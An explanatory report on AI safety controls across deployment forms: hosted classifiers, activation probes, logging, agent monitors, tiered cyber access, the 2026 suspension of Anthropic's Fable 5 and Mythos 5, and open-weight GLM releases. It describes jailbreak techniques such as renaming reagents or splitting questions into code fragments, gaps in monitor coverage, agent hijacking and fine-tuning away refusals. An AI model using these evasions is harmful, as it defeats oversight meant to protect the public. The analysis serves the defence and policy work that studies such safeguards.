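# AI safety controls that depend on how models are deployed

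## Hosted chat models and the safeguards built around them

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI model. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a learned tendency to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs, company procedures or records. Many date from a time when most people used AI by typing messages into a chat window and reading the replies, while the model ran on its developer's computers.

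A hosted model runs on servers controlled by the company that offers it, called the provider. Users reach the model through an app, a website or an API, which is an interface for other software. They do not receive its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere and alter it, so companies that sell access to a model guard them closely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the non-profit research group METR, lists the protection of weights from unauthorised access alongside the measures companies apply when they deploy a model.

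When a model is hosted, every request and reply passes through machines where the provider can install checks, and these checks can greatly change what users can get from the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026, have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in sensitive fields, is available only to vetted people and organisations. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, because its safeguards flag such requests and, on most interfaces, pass them to Opus 4.8.

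### From account check to log

Suppose someone with an ordinary account pastes a program's source code into a chat window. The user asks the model to find a security flaw and then write an exploit, software that uses the flaw to break in. The system handles this request in several stages, which real systems sometimes merge or reorder.

The safeguards on a provider's server start with account gating, in which the provider decides who may use a hosted model and withdraws access when needed. The provider can also decide how much access each user gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares standard access to that model with Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified security defenders. On test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, the model completed 2.4 per cent with standard access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to users it assesses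 as higher risk, under which the model declines a wider range of requests. In worse cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

Next, an input classifier screens the message itself before the model answers. A classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 differ for the two halves of the example request. They permit searching source code for flaws at every level of access, since defenders do it constantly. At general access, they don't permit writing exploits or searching compiled programs for flaws, the latter a technique that Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

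If the message passes, the model may still decline it. The model learns to refuse in training, so this safeguard needs no second program. OpenAI measured these refusals with the surrounding safeguards switched off, using a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because OpenAI had the prompts generated to defeat older models.

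An output classifier then screens the reply. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model, trained to reason about a list of threats, decides whether to block the answer. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a third component that monitors the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. When these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses sending text to the user until another check has finished.

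Screening a user's messages and a model's replies separately leaves gaps that attackers can exploit. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers worked this way and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. But some attackers had the model write "food flavorings" wherever it meant a chemical reagent, so that the reply looked harmless when screened alone. Others scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a body of code and had the model reassemble it. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that examines each reply together with the message that prompted it. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in human testing but used 50 per cent more computing.

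To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic now screens exchanges first with a lightweight probe of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. The combined system adds about 1 per cent to the compute used, against 23.7 per cent for the first generation, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Because the probe works inside the model, the system does not fit neatly into the description of one filter before the model and one after it.

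Some providers also watermark their models' text with a hidden statistical signal that a matching detector can find. InfoQ (2026) describes how software adds the signal as the model writes, by slightly raising the odds of certain words at each step. Anthropic applies this method to Claude models released since 2 August 2026, on its website, through its API and on partner companies' clouds. A watermark only makes the text recognisable later to someone who has the detector, and does not block any output.

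The last safeguard is the log of requests and replies that providers keep for usage monitoring. This means examining requests, outputs and account behaviour for signs of misuse, and it needs records because some attacks can't be detected from any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look like an ordinary failed request. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, with exceptions for certain business customers.

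### Four deployment forms

A deployment form is the way a model reaches its users. The path just described is for hosted chat, where a person writes, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer.

In the second form, the hosted agent, the model still runs on the provider's servers, but it uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. It may edit files, run programs or browse websites for hours. The provider therefore has to guard against harmful actions as well as harmful text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that can pause the job. It examines the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes that the model writes before it acts. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so a harmful action can take place before the pause.

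The monitor's coverage also varies among OpenAI's interfaces, even though they all run on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the Responses API, some requests carry no lasting identifier. The monitor still examines each of these requests individually, but it cannot link them into a single history or stop the work automatically.

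The third form is a closed on-device model. It runs on the user's own phone or computer, but its developer does not publish the weights. The fourth is an open-weights model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download.

"On-device" describes where a model runs, while "open-weight" describes who may have its weights. People often confuse the two because both take the model off the provider's servers. But a phone maker can build a closed model into its phones, and an open-weight model can run in a data centre. Many open-weight models are too large to run comfortably anywhere else. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks what programmers send to AI coding agents, uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Programmers whose prompts pass through that system never handle the weights, although the same weights could also run on a desktop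 computer with no cloud company involved.

How far safeguards should differ between these forms is a question that AI companies have taken up only in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes their practice. It sorts protective measures into five families:

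- limits on what the model knows, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data;
- training that shapes the model's behaviour, including refusals;
- detection of harmful use, followed by some intervention;
- control over who may use the model and what the model may touch;
- help for outsiders who defend against misuse, such as shared threat reports.

The first two families change the model's weights. Detection and access control are mostly built around a running model, and the fifth family operates in the outside world.

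The Frontier Model Forum says the right mix of safeguards depends partly on how a developer makes the model available. Companies that release open weights "may have different practices" from companies that offer an API. The Forum also treats the types of safeguard as partial substitutes, so a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access. It adds that a business adopting an open-weight model can install its own classifiers and monitoring, in which case the business does that work instead of the developer.

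The Forum is fairly pessimistic about the measures inside the weights. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can undo learned refusals with as few as several dozen harmful examples, and it can restore knowledge that developers had tried to remove. The Forum does not work out what each of the five families loses or keeps in each form of release, but it names controls for "different deployment contexts" as an area of continuing work.

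### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

Four questions help identify what a safeguard depends on: where it runs, what information it requires, whether anyone can change or withdraw it after release, and whose cooperation it needs.

Where a safeguard runs matters because whoever controls the machine can usually turn the safeguard off. Safeguards also differ in the data they need, which can range from an account number to the full text of months of conversations. An activation probe needs access to the model's internal activations as it runs. OpenAI has to train and tune such classifiers separately for each model.

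Being able to change safeguards after release matters because they are seldom right the first time. In August 2026 Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards on Fable 5, which had been diverting too many harmless health questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. Users did not have to install anything because the safeguards ran on the server side.

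Safeguards on hosted chat models can depend on the customer's cooperation, which is easy to overlook because the provider seems not to need it. Many banks, hospitals and law firms, for example, could not accept a 30-day record of their prompts on someone else's computers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a system that leaves the model where it was but keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, so the monitoring now relies on the customer's storage. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI has been testing a different arrangement, in which its systems look for misuse across related interactions and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without retaining customer data.

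A rate limit caps the number of requests an account may send in a given period, for example a hundred an hour. Providers use rate limits partly to share out computing capacity, but the limits also slow down anyone who needs hundreds of attempts to find a jailbreak that works.

The rate limit runs on the provider's server, in front of the model. It uses only the identity of the account that sent the request and the number of requests that account has already sent in the past hour. It doesn't need to examine the conversation, which makes it one of the least intrusive safeguards. The provider can tighten, loosen or lift it within minutes, for one customer or for all of them.

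A provider can count an account's requests without the user's help, but limiting them does little if one person can open fifty accounts. The limit therefore depends on the identity checks behind each account. A business that builds its own app on an API may also send requests from thousands of people through a single account, and to the provider they all look like one customer. To limit each person rather than each account, the provider needs the business's help. OpenAI, for example, lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can act against one end user without cutting off the rest.

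Laws can also depend on form. A form-bound rule is a legal rule whose scope is defined by a particular device, service or technique. For example, a by-law against radios on buses does not cover a passenger who plays the same music from a phone. The four questions apply to these rules with small changes. The question of where a safeguard runs becomes which device or business the duty falls on, and the question of what information it needs becomes what an inspector or court must be able to establish. Changing the rule after release usually means going back to a legislature, which takes longer than adjusting a classifier.

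## Account gating and the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Account gating is limited by what the provider knows about its customers. In June 2026 the US government issued an order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 whose application depended on customers' nationality, which Anthropic did not know. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were a public and a restricted version of one model.

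### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

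Legally, the order was a licence requirement. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes the likely instrument, an "is informed" letter, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to require a single company to get a licence for a particular export, without first going through public rule-making. The bureau had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

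Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. He said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

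Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued more broadly that no provider can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so a rule that any model with a narrow jailbreak must be withdrawn would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts.

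Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a strong interest in getting the results it did, but the government's public case contains less that can be checked. At a hearing in July, members of Congress pressed Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, on the basis for the order. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the centre's testing gave little support to a worldwide ban.

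Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that act without human control. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree.

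The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on Lutnick's final letter. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

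So the government accepted a better filter in place of the restriction based on nationality. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide, and Anthropic did not mention any check on users' identities in its account of the settlement.

### What Anthropic controlled and what it did not know

Anthropic could comply with the order on a Friday evening because no customer had a copy of either model. Every request went to a server that first checked the sender's credentials, and Anthropic could stop accepting those credentials. Customers could also reach the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so Anthropic did not control every route alone. When the order ended, it restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the clouds as quickly as possible. Even so, a few companies could carry out the whole recall without Anthropic's users having to do anything.

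To identify which users were foreign persons, Anthropic would have needed identity and residence documents from a user base that it put in the hundreds of millions. The e-mail address and payment card used for billing do not prove citizenship. A network address may suggest which country a request comes from, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States. A passport alone would not have settled every case, because US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

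In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the policy scholar Andrew Reddie (2026) suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make every customer feel the effects of the order. But to avoid a full shutdown, Anthropic would have had to find another way to comply that same evening, and blocking users by location would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access.

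The partial reprieve of 26 June avoided the problem. Lutnick attached a list of organisations and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. Anthropic could enforce this because it can identify an account's organisation far more easily than a user's nationality.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain, because export law was developed for things that cross a border or change hands. Under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software did not count as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they remain on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its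 members thought existing law did not give the government that power.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. The order cut off access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit into the rules. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares this access to sharing software. Under the same regulations, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. A Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers,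 which is less than a compiled program.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but has not given up its claim to the power to impose them. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

### When the account holder is not the user

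Even a perfect list of account holders would miss many of the people a model serves. Suppose a software company in Ohio has built an agent that uses Fable 5 to work through its bug reports. When a contractor in Toronto files a report, the agent sends the relevant code to Fable 5 under the company's API key, and Anthropic logs a request from an American customer. The contractor benefits from the model without holding an account, and may not know which model did the work.

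The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a central difficulty for companies that use AI. It warns that a duty to keep foreign nationals away from a model may extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes prompts or code to it. Some of these systems adopt a provider's newest model automatically, so a company might start using a restricted model without anyone deciding to. The firm advised its clients to trace which of their tools could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, who could use those tools, and whether an outside vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

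Most of that work falls to the customer, because only the customer can know who started the agent. OpenAI's safety identifiers, which let a business label requests by end user, would help a provider distinguish the Toronto contractor from a colleague in Ohio, but they wouldn't show either person's nationality. If an agent starts work on a timer, there may be no particular person behind a request.

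Anthropic has since found a use for this kind of indirect access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products from other companies that run Mythos 5 in the background. A user of such a product might receive suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model directly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike may similarly build OpenAI's cybersecurity models into their own products and services.

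This arrangement reduces the need to know each user, since the product limits what any of them can get. But the provider depends on its partner to keep the interface narrow, and an interface that accepts free-form instructions would bring back much of the original risk. The arrangement also might not satisfy an order like the one in June, which Mayer Brown reads, at its broadest, as covering services in which foreign persons only receive a model's outputs.

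### Access in grades

Switching a model on or off for everyone is a crude use of account gating. Providers more often give different customers different amounts of access, an idea that the researcher Toby Shevlane set out in 2022 under the name "structured access". At the time, the usual choice seemed to be between publishing a model and keeping it private. Shevlane proposed that developers let others use a model without giving them a copy, so that people could benefit from its safer uses while the developer limited the dangerous ones and prevented users from altering or reverse-engineering it.

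Project Glasswing applied account gating to cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in April that Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos line, would go to large technology companies, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access by early June.

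OpenAI admitted more people from the start. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a multi-level programme in which stricter identity checks unlocked more capable tools. OpenAI now offers this kind of access through the two-tier Daybreak. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

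| Tier | Who can get in | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission |
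| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including existing Glasswing members | Testing of safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the usual cybersecurity filters around them |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations with more advanced work | Models with special training for cybersecurity |

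OpenAI needed a separate model for its upper tier because an account setting can remove only the safeguards that surround a model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test made up of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. With ordinary access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them. With Daybreak Blue, which takes the outer filters away, it completed 2.0 per cent, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. (GPT-6 Astra's much higher score with Daybreak Blue came from a different test, on proof-of-concept exploits.)

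Applicants to Daybreak must verify their identity and sign legal attestations about how they will use the models. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. These checks confirm that the user is the person OpenAI approved but can't show what that person will do with the models, so OpenAI also monitors use.

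Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher. These counts don't show how many attackers the access restrictions kept out, which is much harder to measure.

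### Copied answers and open rivals

A competitor can learn from a gated model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. A provider can close the accounts involved once it notices them, but it cannot take back answers the other company has already saved.

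Strict gating should make distillation harder. Someone trying to copy Mythos 5 would have needed access through one of about 200 vetted firms, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards would have withheld most of its answers about cyberattacks, but not its help with ordinary programming. Training on that help could still make a copy better at hacking, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

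How large a role distillation plays is disputed. In late July 2026, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3. One independent index ranked it third among all models, though Moonshot said it still trailed the strongest proprietary ones.

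*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports two sceptical responses to the officials' charge. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think that Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated the effect of distillation, and added that changes in how companies train models are making it less important. Ball's opinion deserves some weight because his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion. Both sides may be right, since Moonshot could have distilled American models on a large scale and still owe most of K3's quality to its own work.

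Account gating can achieve more if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models' answers, because stricter account checks would then slow them down. If they mostly don't, they will reach similar capabilities however carefully Anthropic and OpenAI choose their customers.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published ten days before the shutdown, predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On 16 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off, Z.ai, another Chinese company, published the open-weight model GLM-5.2. In July, Uren reports, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure.

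A few months' head start can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. Anthropic says that defenders are now held back by checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. A flaw that Mythos found in May remains useful to attackers until someone fixes it. Once a comparable model can be downloaded, no provider can stop its use by closing accounts. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and once they were public, no company could have switched the model off in response to a letter like Lutnick's.

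## Open weights and the release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. The company published GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, and released the weights of a much stronger successor, GLM-5.3, on 28 August 2026. Both GLM models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Government institutes, independent researchers and a competitor have tested them, and the results show in some detail what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

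### What is left of a hosted model's safeguards

When someone downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on their own or rented hardware, account gating and rate limits stop working because the user has no account and sends no requests to Z.ai's servers. The user can choose whether to install classifiers, activation probes and watermarking software, although researchers have also tried to build watermarks into model weights. Z.ai has no log of the user's prompts, so it can't notice someone trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden request or find out later what the model helped them do.

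The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so a developer can't apply them to every copy of a published model. A cloud company that hosts GLM-5.3 can still add its own filters and logs. These restrain people who stay on that service, but anyone with bad intentions can move to another host or run a private copy.

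Refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, examined how well GLM-5.2's refusals work when nobody has tampered with them. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so its results don't reflect any filters Z.ai might use on its own service.

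CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two cybersecurity tests in which the model's refusal rates were very different. In one, CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In the other, the model worked as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose, and it never refused. An attacker has little reason to announce a criminal purpose, so the agent test is probably closer to real misuse. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily GLM-5.2 could be misused, because it did not test copies modified to remove refusals.

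Resistance to agent hijacking should survive the publication of a model's weights better than refusals do. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an e-mail or document, hoping that an agent will obey them instead of its user. Resistance to this protects the person running the model, who has every reason to keep it, while refusals restrain that person, who may want to remove them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, but the model was less resistant than American closed models to attacks that an automated system had tailored to it.

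After publishing a model's weights, a developer also can't correct the copies people already have. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it for all users. If someone finds a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, Z.ai can publish an improved version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", since users can copy and share the weights and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

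### How far open models trail closed ones

Because an open-weight release can't be undone, it matters how long defenders have to prepare for it. AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models as this preparation time.

AISI measured the lag by giving models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and finding the closed model that performed most like each open one. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched a closed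 model released five months before it.

AISI also placed models in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier.

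AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag on these two tests. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to attack. However, AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

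The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run through The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Low prices help attackers because repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times, although V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2 on this network.

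CAISI reached a similar estimate with different tests. It found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, and in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. For these comparisons, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure what the models could do without them.

AISI said its July result could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still well short in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's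 JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which would let an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

GLM-5.3 closed much of that distance within weeks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

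Even if the lag between open and closed models stays constant, the models anyone can download become more dangerous as the closed ones do. The lag also helps some defenders much more than others. The companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview from April, but a small business had to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws and send out updates.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

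Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

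The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so it can only have been surprised by how much the model improved. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 per cent, slightly above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, but trailed both of those models.

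Z.ai ran these tests itself and scored them generously. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, each ExploitBench task received credit for everything the model achieved across three revisions, rather than for an average. But CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark and reported 24 per cent in its later Kimi K3 assessment. Both figures are close to Z.ai's own for that model, which makes the large improvement in GLM-5.3 easier to believe.

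The delay was a short version of staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more widely available as its developer gains confidence in its safety. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had its test results, which suggests that the release date depended more on a set schedule than on those results.

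Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. The screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but someone running a private copy doesn't have to use them. Two weeks of early access could still help the chosen partners find and fix some flaws in their software, and those fixes would last whatever happened to the model.

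Most of the published outside testing came after the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis, followed twelve days later. In its simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude is protected by classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers, so the comparison partly measures the difference between two forms of deployment, but it is still the comparison that matters to an attacker choosing a model.

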